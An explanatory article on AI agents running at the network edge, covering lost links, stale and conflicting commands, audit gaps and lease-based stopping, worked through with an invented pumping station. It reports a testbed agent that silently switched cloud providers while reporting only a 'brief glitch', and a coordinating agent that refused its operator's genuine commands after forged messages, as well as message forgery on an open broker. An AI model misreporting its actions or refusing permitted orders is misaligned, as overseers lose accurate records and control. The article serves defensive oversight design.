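# Risks of AI agents at the network edge: lost connections, limited hardware and physical harm

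## What an edge agent is and how it differs from a cloud agent

An edge agent is an AI system that perceives, decides and acts in a loop on or near the device it controls, such as a household hub, a robot arm, a car or a pump. A cloud agent runs in a data centre and mostly acts on software, such as files, databases, web pages and accounts. Edge agents carry risks of their own because the network link to the people responsible for them can fail, and because the device's hardware fixes how much computing power, memory and energy they have. Their actions also change physical things, which cannot be restored from a backup.

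An agent works in a repeated loop rather than answering once and stopping. For example, a camera system is an agent if it sees a parcel, opens a gate and checks that the gate has moved, but not if it only labels objects. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Agentic AI and Agentification* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, based on a continuous loop of perception, reasoning and action. Many recent systems do this reasoning with a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can also call software tools.

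The network edge is the part of a network closest to the source of the data, either the device itself or a small computer at the same site. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security defines edge AI by local inference (running a trained model on new input) and local decisions, so a system that also relies on the cloud can still qualify. An actuator, such as a motor, valve, lock or relay, turns a command into a physical effect. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the actuator in a connected device as the portion "capable of changing something in the physical world".

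### Once round the loop

The loop has five steps: sense, infer, command, confirm, record. During sensing, software on a microcontroller, the one-chip computer inside a thermostat or motor controller, often reduces the raw signal to a few statistics and discards the rest (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026, *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*). The model then infers what to do, and the software translates its output ("turn on the light") into a call to a specific device driver.

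Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, timed what follows in a working home installation. Their agents ran on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small Intel computer, and controlled lights, switches and a speaker. The machines exchanged messages through MQTT, a lightweight protocol in which a central program, the broker, passes each message to its subscribers. Over 150 commands, the average times were:

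- 36.4 milliseconds for the agent's command to reach the broker
- 28.6 milliseconds to read the device's present state
- 27.6 milliseconds to carry out the command, here switching a light
- 24.1 milliseconds to confirm the new state

The total was about 117 milliseconds, and 95% of commands finished within 152 milliseconds. Timing started when the agent sent its command, so it excludes the time the model took to decide.

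The confirmation step can mislead because it returns only the state a device reports. A relay can report "on" when the lamp is not lit or no water is moving in the pipe. In this testbed, the audit messages travelled through the same broker as the commands, so a fault in the broker would interrupt both the agent's actions and the record of them.

### Where the model runs and where commands travel

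Zhan and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: cloud-hosted, edge-local and hybrid.

A cloud agent's model runs in a data centre. The device sends sensor readings over the internet and receives commands back, so every decision requires a round trip, which Rüb and Gerhards put at 100 to 500 milliseconds. They see little alternative to cloud hosting for the smallest devices, because a typical microcontroller has less than 512 kilobytes of working memory. A language model with a billion weights needs roughly 500 megabytes, about a thousand times that limit, even after quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits, here four).

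When the link fails, a cloud-hosted agent can no longer make decisions for the device, which is left with whatever simple rules are in its built-in software. Something similar happened on the night of 17 August 2026, when Google Home speakers and displays stopped responding to voice commands, for some users for most of twelve hours. The phone app could still control the same devices, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again*. The fault was in Google's service, not in users' home networks, but the two kinds of failure look the same to someone at home.

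An edge-local arrangement keeps the model on the device or on another machine at the same site, and commands travel over a wire or the local network. Losing the internet doesn't interrupt the control loop, but it cuts off new orders, software updates and remote supervision from outside the site. The model usually has to be smaller. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists several edge-local systems that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device controls two-armed and humanoid robots from embedded hardware, and the much smaller SmolVLA runs in real time on an ordinary processor. Where several machines share the work, as in the home testbed, the local network or the broker can still fail.

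A hybrid agent makes fast decisions on the device and does heavy reasoning in the cloud, so commands may come from either place. The first Gemini Robotics model works this way. Its large "backbone" runs in the cloud and responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot turns the response into movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports a total delay of about 250 milliseconds from camera image to a short sequence of movements.

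A hybrid agent's designers divide its work between the device and the cloud, and that division determines what the agent loses when the connection drops. In the robot controller of *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the onboard part never waits for the cloud, but combines the current camera image with the latest planning information it has received, however old. This keeps the robot's motion smooth through ordinary delays. Judging from the design, not from any test of it, a lost connection would not by itself stop the robot, and the arm could keep following an ageing plan unless someone added a check on the plan's age.

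Waymo's driverless cars divide the work differently. The onboard computer drives, and remote staff advise it on request when a scene is ambiguous. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, the company says that advice arrives within seconds on average, that the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime, and that it can reject the advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which sent questions to seven self-driving companies in early 2026, treats the use of remote staff as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are.

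### Most "edge" systems are hybrids

*Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count, classifying 45 published studies of systems built from several cooperating language-model components. In seven studies, the systems kept both reasoning and action local. In ten, they started at the edge and turned to a stronger system, usually a large cloud model, when a task was hard or the local model's confidence was low. In another sixteen, they spread their components across devices, nearby servers and the cloud. The remaining twelve studies dealt with other matters, such as shared training, memory or approval rules. Systems that divide the work therefore outnumber purely local ones by 26 to 7. The count covers research papers, mostly from 2025 and 2026, so it is weak evidence of how many products of each kind people own.

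The label "edge" can be misleading. Zhan and colleagues call their installation an edge-local swarm, but its three agents used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which they reached over the internet through cloud providers. Only the traffic between agents and devices stayed in the house. Judged by where the models run, the testbed is a hybrid. If the internet had failed, the lights would still have been reachable, but the agents would have had no model to decide what to do with them. For any particular product, it is useful to find out which of the five steps still work without an internet connection.

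### What an edge operator cannot assume

People who run cloud agents take certain conveniences for granted, most of which are weaker or missing at the edge.

| Convenience | Cloud agent | Edge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Logs arrive while the agent acts | Logs wait on the device until the link returns |
| Immediate revocation | The operator withdraws access or stops the program at once | A stop order needs a working link or a person on site |
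| Quick patching | One central change updates the service | Every device needs the update, and some are offline or busy |
| Spare computing power | The operator rents more machines | Processor, memory and battery stay as built |
| Restorable state | Backups bring back files and databases | Spilled water and broken parts stay as they are |

The table is based mostly on engineering reasoning, not measurement, and every entry in the cloud column describes only the usual case. For example, cloud agents can also take actions they can't undo, such as sending an email.

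Because edge devices have less computing power, an agent program that behaves well in a data centre may behave worse at the edge, even if its code is unchanged. Software for cloud agents often handles a hard task by starting extra helper agents, or by letting a very large model make mistakes until it recovers. Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Scaling* that each extra helper on a small device uses battery power and memory and produces heat, and that a small model is less able to recover from a run of errors. Safety checks compete for the same resources, and Zhan and colleagues expect edge hardware to run only quick checks locally and leave fuller ones to the cloud.

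### Why people choose the edge anyway

Engineers most readily cite response time as the reason to run an agent at the edge. Tian and colleagues estimate that an autonomous task commonly takes 50 to 100 sequential actions, and that network overhead adds 200 to 500 milliseconds to each one when the agent runs in the cloud. The total runs from 10 seconds (50 × 0.2) to 50 seconds (100 × 0.5). Their position paper argues for the edge, and this sum leaves out the time a local model takes to generate its output. They also estimate that local models on current consumer chips produce 30 to 80 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed, a 100-token reply takes between 1.3 and 3.3 seconds, several times the network overhead it avoids. The edge is faster when the local model is small and its output short, or when the cloud model is itself slow. A local rule is much faster for simple reactions,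 such as stopping a motor that vibrates too much.

Bandwidth matters wherever sensors produce more data than the link can carry, or than the owner wants to pay to send. A device that records a motor's vibration can send a few numbers summarizing it instead of the whole recording.

The privacy argument for edge agents is that data that never leaves the building cannot leak from someone else's server. Reddi, in *Generative AI at the Edge*, gives the example of smart glasses, whose wearers would otherwise stream everything they see to a company. Only two of the 45 studies that Moghaddam and colleagues examined measured privacy directly, although several more gave it as the reason for keeping the model local. Zhan and colleagues did measure it, and found that no device traffic left their local network during a ten-minute session of 280 operations. But when they sent the phone agent more sensor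 data than its model could hold, the software switched to a different cloud provider without telling anyone, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch".

Another reason to run an agent at the edge is that it can keep working during outages. Reddi imagines a surgical instrument that must work in an operating room without internet access, and Tian and colleagues imagine a satellite that must diagnose its own faults before it could send data to the ground and get an answer back. This reason is hard to reconcile with the table above, because an agent built to keep working without a link also keeps working when nobody can see or stop it. Researchers have also done little to test the benefit. Moghaddam and colleagues found only three studies devoted to keeping an agent's memory and connections intact as networks change, and none tested its method under the dropped links it was designed to handle.

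### Edge agents in use in 2026

The most familiar examples are in homes. Zhan and colleagues name the SwitchBot AI Hub, which is marketed for its local AI features, and Home Assistant, a home-automation program that now lets conversational agents operate household devices. For the agents in their testbed, they used OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that runs on ordinary computers and phones.

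Vehicles operate at a larger scale. Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

Industrial use is harder to judge. Tools for building such systems exist, and *AgentWare* (2026) describes agents whose sensing, reasoning and actuation run as separate services on machines ranging from small devices to data centres. Moghaddam and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, whose systems include an agent that forecasts energy use for small manufacturers and another that tries each factory action on a simulated copy of the plant first. Only two of the studies used data from live operation, and those concerned business data pipelines and cloud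 servers. Evidence about language-model agents that move machinery comes almost entirely from prototypes, whereas evidence about vehicles comes from public roads. Findings about one do not necessarily apply to the other, because a car's driving system and a language model calling tools fail in different ways.

### A pumping station

An invented pumping station makes the physical side easy to calculate. Its tank holds 100 cubic metres and now contains 60. The pump adds 2 cubic metres a minute and nothing flows out. After *t* minutes of pumping the tank contains

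V(t) = 60 + 2t

cubic metres. The free space is 100 − 60 = 40, so the tank overflows after 40 ÷ 2 = 20 minutes. An agent on site reads the level sensor and controls the relay that switches the pump, which is the actuator. A planner in the cloud can send it orders, for example to start or stop filling. The station is a hybrid.

The pump adds about 17 litres during half a second of network delay, which hardly matters in a tank this size. But if it keeps running for five minutes without contact, the volume reaches 70 cubic metres. An outage as long as Google Home's would last more than thirty times as long as it takes to fill the free space.

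Suppose the link fails while the pump is on. If the whole agent ran in the cloud, the relay would stay closed unless the device had its own shutoff rule, and the water would overflow at minute 20. An edge-local agent could keep reading the water level and switch the pump off in time, but nobody could check remotely that it had. In the hybrid station, the result depends on what the local agent does with the planner's last order and how long it treats that order as valid.

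## How a network partition leads to conflicting and outdated commands

During a network partition, parts of a system keep running but cannot exchange messages. At the pumping station, the cloud planner and the local agent can both keep making decisions, each with only part of the information. Their orders may conflict, and an order the planner sends during the partition may reach the pump long after the reason for it has gone.

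### Why a device has to guess

Suppose the planner sends the station a short message every second to show that it is still running, and the messages stop. The planner may have crashed, the link may have failed, or the messages may only be late. The station cannot tell which. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) points out that if messages can take any length of time to arrive and the computers have no clocks, no program can tell a lost message from a delayed one.

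With a clock, the station can use a timeout, which means that it waits for a set time and then treats the planner as gone. Gilbert and Lynch give the waiting time that would make this reliable. If every message arrives within a known time t_msg or not at all, and the other computer handles it within t_local, then any reply must arrive within

2 × t_msg + t_local.

With half a second per message and a tenth of a second for handling, the station would have to wait 1.1 seconds.

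Few real networks guarantee a maximum delay. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes an incident at the code-hosting site GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. Programs can also freeze, sometimes for several minutes, while they clear unused data from memory. Kleppmann therefore calls a timeout "just a guess" that something is wrong.

A long timeout leaves the pump following an old order. At 2 cubic metres a minute, a ten-minute timeout lets in 20 cubic metres, half the tank's free space, before the local agent takes over. A five-second timeout lets in only 167 litres, but a 90-second delay like GitHub's would trigger it even if the planner were still running. A two-minute timeout would outlast that delay and let in 4 cubic metres, which this tank can hold. No single timeout suits every machine, since a car travelling at 25 metres per second would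 cover 3 kilometres in the same two minutes.

Acting too readily on a missed signal can itself cause an outage. In October 2025, automatic checks at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, began to fail on healthy equipment because new servers had gone into service before their network settings reached them. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the checking system repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back. The extra load slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover (a switch to backup equipment), which took more capacity out of service. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off the automatic failover.

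### The CAP theorem

Better software cannot remove the underlying conflict. The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a networked service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it. They define the terms as follows:

- **Consistency:** all reads and writes fit into one order in which each appears to happen at a single instant, as if one computer handled them one at a time. A read that begins after a write has finished must therefore return that value or a later one.
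- **Availability:** every request that reaches a working computer eventually gets a response.
- **Partition tolerance:** the other guarantees hold even when the network loses any number of messages between computers.

The theorem is that no system for reading and writing a shared value can guarantee both availability and consistency in a network that can lose messages. To see why, suppose two computers, the planner and the station, each hold a copy of the pump's setting, which begins as "off", and the network loses every message between them.

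1. Someone writes "on" at the planner. Availability requires the planner to confirm the write, although it cannot reach the station.
2. Afterwards, someone reads the setting at the station. Availability requires the station to answer.
3. The station has received no message, so its situation is the same as if nobody had written anything. It must answer "off".
4. Consistency requires the answer "on", because the write finished before the read began. The two requirements contradict each other.

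Gilbert and Lynch show that even with clocks, a system cannot guarantee both consistency and availability if messages can be lost. Clocks do allow a system that is consistent whenever all messages arrive on time and returns outdated values only when some are lost.

*Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) points out that partitions can always occur, so the choice is between consistency and availability. The theorem's common summary, "pick two of three", wrongly suggests that a designer could do without partition tolerance. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) questions whether the theorem is much use for practical design and proposes instead to study how strongly network delay affects each operation's response time. This objection matters for machines because the theorem's definition of availability has no time limit, so a brake that responded after an hour would count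 as available.

Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems*, deal with this by measuring everything in units of time. For a controller that receives data from one source, and leaving out the controller's own processing delay, their result reduces to

A = max(0, L − C).

Here A is how long the controller must wait before it acts, L is the delay in receiving the data (including computing time and clock error), and C is how old the controller's data may be. If the data takes 90 seconds to arrive and the pump controller can accept data 60 seconds old, it must wait 30 seconds. During a partition L grows without limit, so the wait or the age of the data must too. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021), an earlier paper on the same result, explains that this makes the CAP theorem a special case.

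### Refusing a command is also a physical decision

Lee and colleagues apply their formula to two designs for cars. In one, a camera system and the driver's pedal both control the brakes. The brakes must respond to the pedal at once, even if the latest camera result has not arrived, so availability comes first. The design allows camera data to be up to 10 milliseconds old and requires a response within 3 milliseconds. That leaves at most 13 milliseconds for computing, network delay and clock error combined, which almost certainly rules out processing the images in the cloud.

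In the other design, prototyped in a driving simulator, self-driving cars share an intersection. No car may enter until all of them agree on who has the right of way. Consistency comes first, so late messages make the cars wait. One car could contain both systems, so designers have to decide separately for each kind of command whether consistency comes first.

A design that rejects commands during a partition also has to specify what the actuator does in the meantime. When a database rejects a request, the user sees an error and the data stays as it was, but a machine's surroundings keep changing. If the pump is running and its relay rejects all commands until the planner and the station agree, the water keeps rising. If the pump is off, the tank stays unfilled, which could matter to whoever depends on the water. Waiting works at the intersection for a car that can safely stand still before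 the line, but not for one already halfway across.

### Two controllers in charge at once

Suppose the station's link fails at 13:58 and the local agent, which has a two-minute timeout, takes control of the pump at 14:00. The planner is still running in its data centre and keeps issuing commands. These have no effect while the partition blocks every route to the pump. But if another route survives, such as a mobile connection directly to the relay, or if the link comes back, the pump receives commands from both controllers and carries out whichever came last. Engineers call this split brain.

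Some current advice for edge agents makes such handovers routine. In *Disconnected but resilient*, written for Google Cloud, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) recommend that robots, drones and vehicles switch automatically from a large cloud model to a smaller local one when the connection drops. They want the local model to keep the current context, but give no rule for returning control to the cloud model or for handling orders it has already sent.

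Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, prevents split brain by waiting before it replaces a program that must never run in two copies. Red Hat's *When node lost, unexpectedly why StatefulSet pods are rescheduled* explains that Kubernetes does not delete such a program just because its machine is unreachable, since the program may still be working. An operator can force the deletion, but Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* warns that this can produce two copies with the same identity and lose data. A pump managed this way could remain without a working controller until somebody visited the site.

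Fencing tokens make a takeover safer. When a controller takes command, it receives a number higher than the previous controller's and attaches it to every order. The device stores the highest number it has received and rejects any order with a lower one. In Kleppmann's example, a program with number 33 freezes, and its lease, a permission that expires unless renewed, runs out. Another program receives number 34 and writes to the shared storage. When the frozen program resumes and sends its write, the storage server rejects it. At the pumping station, if the planner held number 7 and the local agent number 8, the relay would reject the planner's old orders.

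The device itself must make this check at the moment it acts, because a controller that checks its own authority and then sends an order can freeze between the two steps. The same AWS outage began with this kind of mistake. Several copies of a program applied successive plans for directing traffic to the DynamoDB database service. Each copy checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One copy was badly delayed, and by the time it wrote its plan, another had applied a much newer one. The old plan replaced the new one, and a clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, leaving the service without any addresses. Customers could not open new connections for almost three hours, and engineers had to correct the fault by hand. This happened in a data centre, but the same sequence of events can occur in an edge device that receives delayed orders.

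Fencing tokens have limits too. A bare relay cannot store or compare numbers, so every order has to pass through a small computer in front of it. The device can also check an order only against numbers it has already received. It will accept an outdated order numbered 7 if nothing numbered 8 has arrived yet, so a new controller should register its number with the device before doing anything else.

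The numbers must come from a reliable source. Kleppmann notes that a counter on one computer is lost if that computer fails, while counters on several computers go out of sync. Several computers can agree on the next number by majority vote, but the planner and the station are only two, and neither is a majority when the link is down. It is probably simplest to keep the counter at the station. The planner then could not take command during a partition, which is usually the right result for a pump it cannot monitor.

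### Records that drift apart

During a partition, each side also keeps its own record of events. In October 2018, maintenance work cut the connection between GitHub's US East Coast network hub and its main data centre for 43 seconds. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), failover software moved control of the databases to the West Coast. The East Coast servers had accepted several seconds of changes that the West Coast never received, and the West Coast then accepted nearly 40 minutes of changes that the East Coast lacked. Because neither copy was complete, engineers could not safely switch control back to the East Coast.

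The 43-second network cut led to 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service at GitHub. One of its busiest database groups had 954 unshared changes. GitHub expected to resolve some of the differences automatically and ask users about others.

Language-model agents can get out of sync without a partition. This happened within minutes in the home testbed of Zhan and colleagues, where each agent kept its own copy of shared information.

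Software can merge some records automatically after reconnection. Conflict-free replicated data types are data structures that let each computer change its own copy independently. The copies match once the computers have exchanged all their changes. Event logs are easy to merge because the result can contain every event from either side. A single value, such as the water level, needs a rule for resolving conflicts, and a common rule is to keep the entry with the latest timestamp.

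Gilbert and Lynch describe a suitable weaker guarantee called *t*-connected consistency. It permits outdated answers while the network is losing messages. Once no messages have been lost for longer than a time *t*, operations that begin afterwards must be ordered after those that finished before the loss-free period began. This limits how long the records can disagree once messages are getting through, but the guarantee does not apply to the physical tank.

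Merged records can match and still give the wrong water level. Suppose the planner stored a level of 60 cubic metres at 14:03, based on its last reading, and the station measured 95 at 14:17:30. If the station's clock is 20 minutes slow, it stamps the measurement 13:57:30. The latest-timestamp rule then keeps the planner's older figure, so both copies show 60 even though the tank holds 95.

Correct timestamps would fix that error, but a record of a physical quantity also goes out of date as the quantity changes. *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) gives the example of a car moving at 25 metres per second towards a rock that is 75 metres away at 10:59:57. One second later the distance is 50 metres, so two identical records that still show 75 are both wrong.

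Merging the logs also cannot reverse what the machines have already done. If each controller ordered 20 cubic metres during the partition and the pump delivered both, the merged log would correctly list two fills, and the tank, which began at 60, would be full. The station therefore needs a new sensor reading after reconnection, before either controller issues another order.

### Orders that arrive late

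Messaging systems often store commands for offline devices, which is useful for software updates but dangerous for a command such as "start the pump". EMQX's *Introduction to MQTT Message Expiry Interval* (2023) explains that an MQTT broker can keep messages for a disconnected device and deliver them when it reconnects. By default, these messages never expire. Delays can also occur without a visible outage. *MP-Mediator*, a defence system for smart homes, addresses attacks that delay a fire alarm or a door-lock command for seconds to hours without triggering an alert.

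The obvious remedy is an expiry time. Version 5.0 of the MQTT standard, published by the standards body OASIS, lets a sender give each message a lifetime, and the broker must delete the message if that lifetime ends before delivery begins. However, the broker doesn't count the time a message takes to reach it. /n software's *OutgoingMessageMessageExpInterval Property* notes that the remaining lifetime sent to the device is the original lifetime minus the time the message waited in the server. If a command with a five-minute lifetime takes four minutes to reach the broker, it can be nine minutes old and still count as valid.

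A stricter design puts a deadline in the order, such as "not after 14:08", and the device checks the deadline against its own clock just before switching the relay. This check is only as accurate as the clock, so if the clock runs five minutes slow, the device will accept the order until 14:13.

Expiry can also discard messages that people still want. When GitHub restarted its services in 2018, more than five million notifications to other programs were waiting. The software dropped about 200,000 that had passed their time limit, and engineers then paused processing to lengthen the limit. At the pumping station, an order to start filling should expire quickly, but a late order to stop is usually still worth obeying.

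Commands can also arrive twice. At one of MQTT's delivery levels, a device may receive duplicate copies of a message, and in the home testbed a repeated command made the system act again. This makes a command like "add 20 cubic metres" dangerous, because carrying it out twice takes the tank from 60 to 100. "Fill to 80" is safe to repeat, because the tank is already at 80 the second time and nothing changes. Programmers call such commands idempotent.

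A command that is safe to repeat may still be unsafe if it arrives late. Repeating "switch the pump on" has no effect while the pump is running, but a delayed copy of the command will restart the pump if another controller has since switched it off.

### A start order that is 15 minutes old

These problems can all occur in one afternoon at the pumping station. The tank again holds 60 of its 100 cubic metres, and the relay executes any command it receives.

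- **13:58** The link fails with the pump off.
- **14:00** The local agent takes command with number 8 and starts the pump.
- **14:03** The planner, still using number 7 and a reading of 60, sends an order to start the pump. The order waits in a broker in the cloud.
- **14:17:30** The tank reaches 60 + 2 × 17.5 = 95 cubic metres, and the local agent stops the pump.
- **14:18** The link returns and the broker delivers the order, now 15 minutes old.

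The tank has 5 cubic metres of free space. If the pump starts and nobody intervenes, the tank overflows after 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 minutes, at 14:20:30. The table shows what each remedy would do on its own.

| Remedy | Result at 14:18 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the records | The pump starts | A merge does not cancel an order already on its way |
| A repeatable order, "switch on" | The pump starts | The order still has an effect because the pump is off |
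| Fencing tokens | The relay rejects number 7 because it has seen number 8 | They miss a late order if command has not changed hands |
| A five-minute expiry time | The broker has already deleted the order | It misses shorter delays |
| A target level, "fill to 80" | The station reads 95 and leaves the pump off | A faulty level sensor defeats it |

Fencing tokens and the expiry time both stop this order, but either could fail if events were slightly different. If a worker had filled the tank by hand and the planner had never lost command, number 7 would still be valid. If the planner had sent its order at 14:14, the order would have arrived four minutes later, before it expired, and the tank would still have overflowed at 14:20:30. The target level prevents the overflow in both cases because the station compares the order with the current water level. Using a target level requires a working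 level sensor and a device that can read it, so it is worth combining with the other two methods.

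## Monitoring, stopping and updating an agent that is out of contact

When the link to the pumping station fails, the planner loses contact with the agent, and so do the people who run the station. They can no longer read the agent's logs as events happen, send a stop order, withdraw its credentials (the digital proof that it may use the pump), change its rules or install a patch.

Some of these losses matter more than others. A log is still worth reading an hour late, but by then a stop order may be too late to prevent an overflow. A missing patch may not matter for weeks, unless it would fix the fault causing the trouble.

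Meyer and Larmanjat want operators to be able to "patch or halt rogue agents even in disconnected environments", but they don't explain how. Their example is revoking an agent's credentials the moment it tries to export raw video. That works only if the component that checks the credentials receives notice of the revocation. When a device is out of contact, the agent's permission has to expire automatically, and the device has to do its own checking and recording.

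### The audit gap

The audit gap is the time during which an agent has acted but no overseer can see the record. For a single action during an outage, the gap lasts until the link returns and the record reaches the operator. The pumping station's 20-minute outage ended at 14:18, so the operator could see the record of the pump's 14:00 start only after at least 18 minutes, and that of its 14:17:30 stop only after at least 30 seconds.

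In Zhan and colleagues' home testbed, an average of 117 milliseconds passed between a command and the confirmed change, and a monitoring program must wait roughly that long for the full record when the network is working. A door lock takes about 500 milliseconds to move and a motorized valve one to two seconds, so a monitor could in principle intervene before either finished moving. A solid-state relay switches in under 5 milliseconds, too fast for a monitor to intervene. These figures exclude the time a monitor needs to judge the command and send its own order, so a monitor built on a slow language model would probably act too late to stop the door lock as well.

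The delay was about 300 times longer when the network changed. The researchers turned off Wi-Fi on the phone that hosted one of the agents, which forced its connection onto a USB cable, and sent a test message every half second. No message got through for 35.7 seconds, and the phone's network software took 33.6 of those seconds to recover. In 50 separate trials, a program reconnected to the message broker in 9.3 milliseconds on average, so better messaging software would not have shortened the outage much. A second network connection that was already open might have.

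The USB route is mainly for Android developers. Zhan and colleagues expect a phone that moves from Wi-Fi to a mobile network to recover faster, and they call their figure a conservative upper bound. That bound may hold for phones in homes, but a remote pumping station can lose its link for hours.

It is also unclear how much the phone agent could have done during the blackout. Its commands to the lights went through the broker it had lost contact with, so the main risk was an action taken just before the Wi-Fi went off. Its model ran in the cloud, so it probably could not have made new decisions either. An agent with a local model and a wired connection to its own actuator could have made new decisions and carried them out, but the study did not test one. At the pumping station, 35.7 seconds of unobserved pumping would add about 1.2 cubic metres.

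### Problems that remain when the link works

Oversight also depends on knowing which agent sent a command. Zhan and colleagues examined 100 commands from cooperating agents, and every one carried a sender, a time and an identification number. The agents filled in these details themselves, and nothing in the testbed verified them. The message broker accepted messages with no sender, messages in another agent's name and messages sent straight to a safety channel. Any program with access to the broker could therefore impersonate an agent and issue commands, and the log would list the wrong sender.

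After the tests with forged messages, the coordinating agent began to treat everything on the channel as possibly hostile and refused genuine commands from its operator, which the researchers had not expected. A human administrator had to confirm the commands through Telegram, a separate messaging app, before the agent would accept them. Conventional control software would not start to distrust a channel because of the content of earlier messages. This was one observation during normal use, not a controlled experiment, but it means a stop order can reach a language-model agent and still fail.

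The testbed's logs also failed to record the phone agent's silent switch to another cloud provider, which the researchers had triggered with 109 kilobytes of sensor data. The messages between agents looked the same before and after the switch, and it did not appear in any audit record. Only a capture of the network traffic showed it, with ten address lookups for Anthropic's service where there had been none before. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends monitoring outbound traffic for unexpected destinations, which would have detected the switch.

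The paper describes this test inconsistently. It says the data was too large for the phone's "local model", but its equipment section lists a cloud model for the phone agent. If the list is right, the agent's data was already leaving the house, and the overload only changed which company received it. All these results come from one home with three agents, one broker and one home-automation program, and the researchers tested no remedies, such as signed messages.

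### Why a confirmed stop order can mislead

An agent's work may continue even after the agent confirms a stop order. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has already placed a job in another machine's queue. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's credential and sees its program exit. The queued job can still run because none of these steps affects the queue.

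In software tests, an already scheduled action still went ahead in three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew its authority centrally. It did not go ahead in two runs that also blocked the old authority at the point of action, or in two other tests, one with a restart and one with an outdated process.

Zhu and Wang's system can report that work has stopped, that it has not, or that its status is unknown. It never counts a timeout or network partition as a successful stop. The pumping station operator's screen should therefore show "unknown" during an outage, even if the agent's last message confirmed a stop order.

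### How a lease stops an agent without a message

A lease allows the operator to conclude that an agent has stopped even when the agent is out of contact. The operator stops renewing the agent's permission and waits for it to expire. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the method in *Leases* for computers that keep local copies of shared files. In their example, a workstation may use its copy of a file for ten seconds without asking the server. If the workstation becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to run out before it changes the file.

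Suppose the operator last renewed an agent's lease at time *r* and decides at a later time *s* to stop the agent. If the lease has length *L* and the clocks can be wrong by at most ε, the agent loses its permission no later than

r + L + ε ≤ s + L + ε.

The agent can therefore act for at most L + ε after the decision, however long the partition lasts.

At the pumping station, the pump starts at minute 0 with 60 cubic metres in the tank and adds 2 cubic metres per minute. The operator renews the lease at minute 2, and then the link fails. A 10-minute lease stops the pump at minute 12, when the tank holds 60 + 2 × 12 = 84 cubic metres. A 30-minute lease would let the pump run until minute 32, but the tank overflows at minute 20.

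A short lease has a cost too, because any outage longer than the lease halts useful work. If the operator renews every *p* minutes, the lease may already be *p* minutes old when the link fails. Work is then certain to continue only through outages of up to L − p. To survive an outage of length *D* and still stop before damage occurs at time *H* after the last renewal, the lease must satisfy

D + p ≤ L ≤ H − ε.

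The table applies this to the pumping station, with a renewal every minute and negligible clock error.

| Lease length | Lease ends | Water in the tank | Longest outage certain not to interrupt work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Minute 4 | 68 cubic metres | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | Minute 12 | 84 cubic metres | 9 minutes |
| 18 minutes | Minute 20 | 100 cubic metres, full | 17 minutes |
| 30 minutes | Minute 32 | Overflows from minute 20 | 29 minutes |

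If an outage lasts longer than the machine takes to cause damage, any lease short enough to be safe will expire during the outage and interrupt the machine's work. The time to damage also changes. With 90 cubic metres in the tank, the pump needs only five minutes to fill it, so a lease that was safe earlier in the day is now too long.

Gray and Cheriton point out that a slow clock at the leaseholder is dangerous because it lets the leaseholder continue too long, while a fast one only makes it stop or renew early. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. Over a 10-minute lease that is 12 milliseconds, but a clock left uncorrected for a month could be 52 seconds wrong. It is therefore safer to give the lease as a duration than as an expiry time.

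The station should start timing the lease when it sends a renewal request, because a reply that spent ten minutes in the network would otherwise extend the lease by ten minutes. *Bodega* (2025), a paper on keeping copies of data consistent, adds a margin on both sides. The leaseholder stops slightly before the lease ends, and the other computer waits slightly longer than the lease before it treats the permission as expired.

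### Leases tested on language-model agents

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applied the idea to groups of language-model agents. A controlling agent issues a signed message, or heartbeat, every ten seconds. The other agents must attach a recent heartbeat to every request, and the service that receives the request checks its age against a local clock. The check requires no network connection. With a 30-second age limit, the longest time an agent can continue after its controller stops is

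30 + 10 + ε seconds.

The extra ten seconds arise because the system counts time in whole heartbeat intervals. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds, compared with up to 3,600 seconds for the one-hour access tokens that many online services use. When the checking service's clock was 30 seconds slow, the time rose to 70 seconds.

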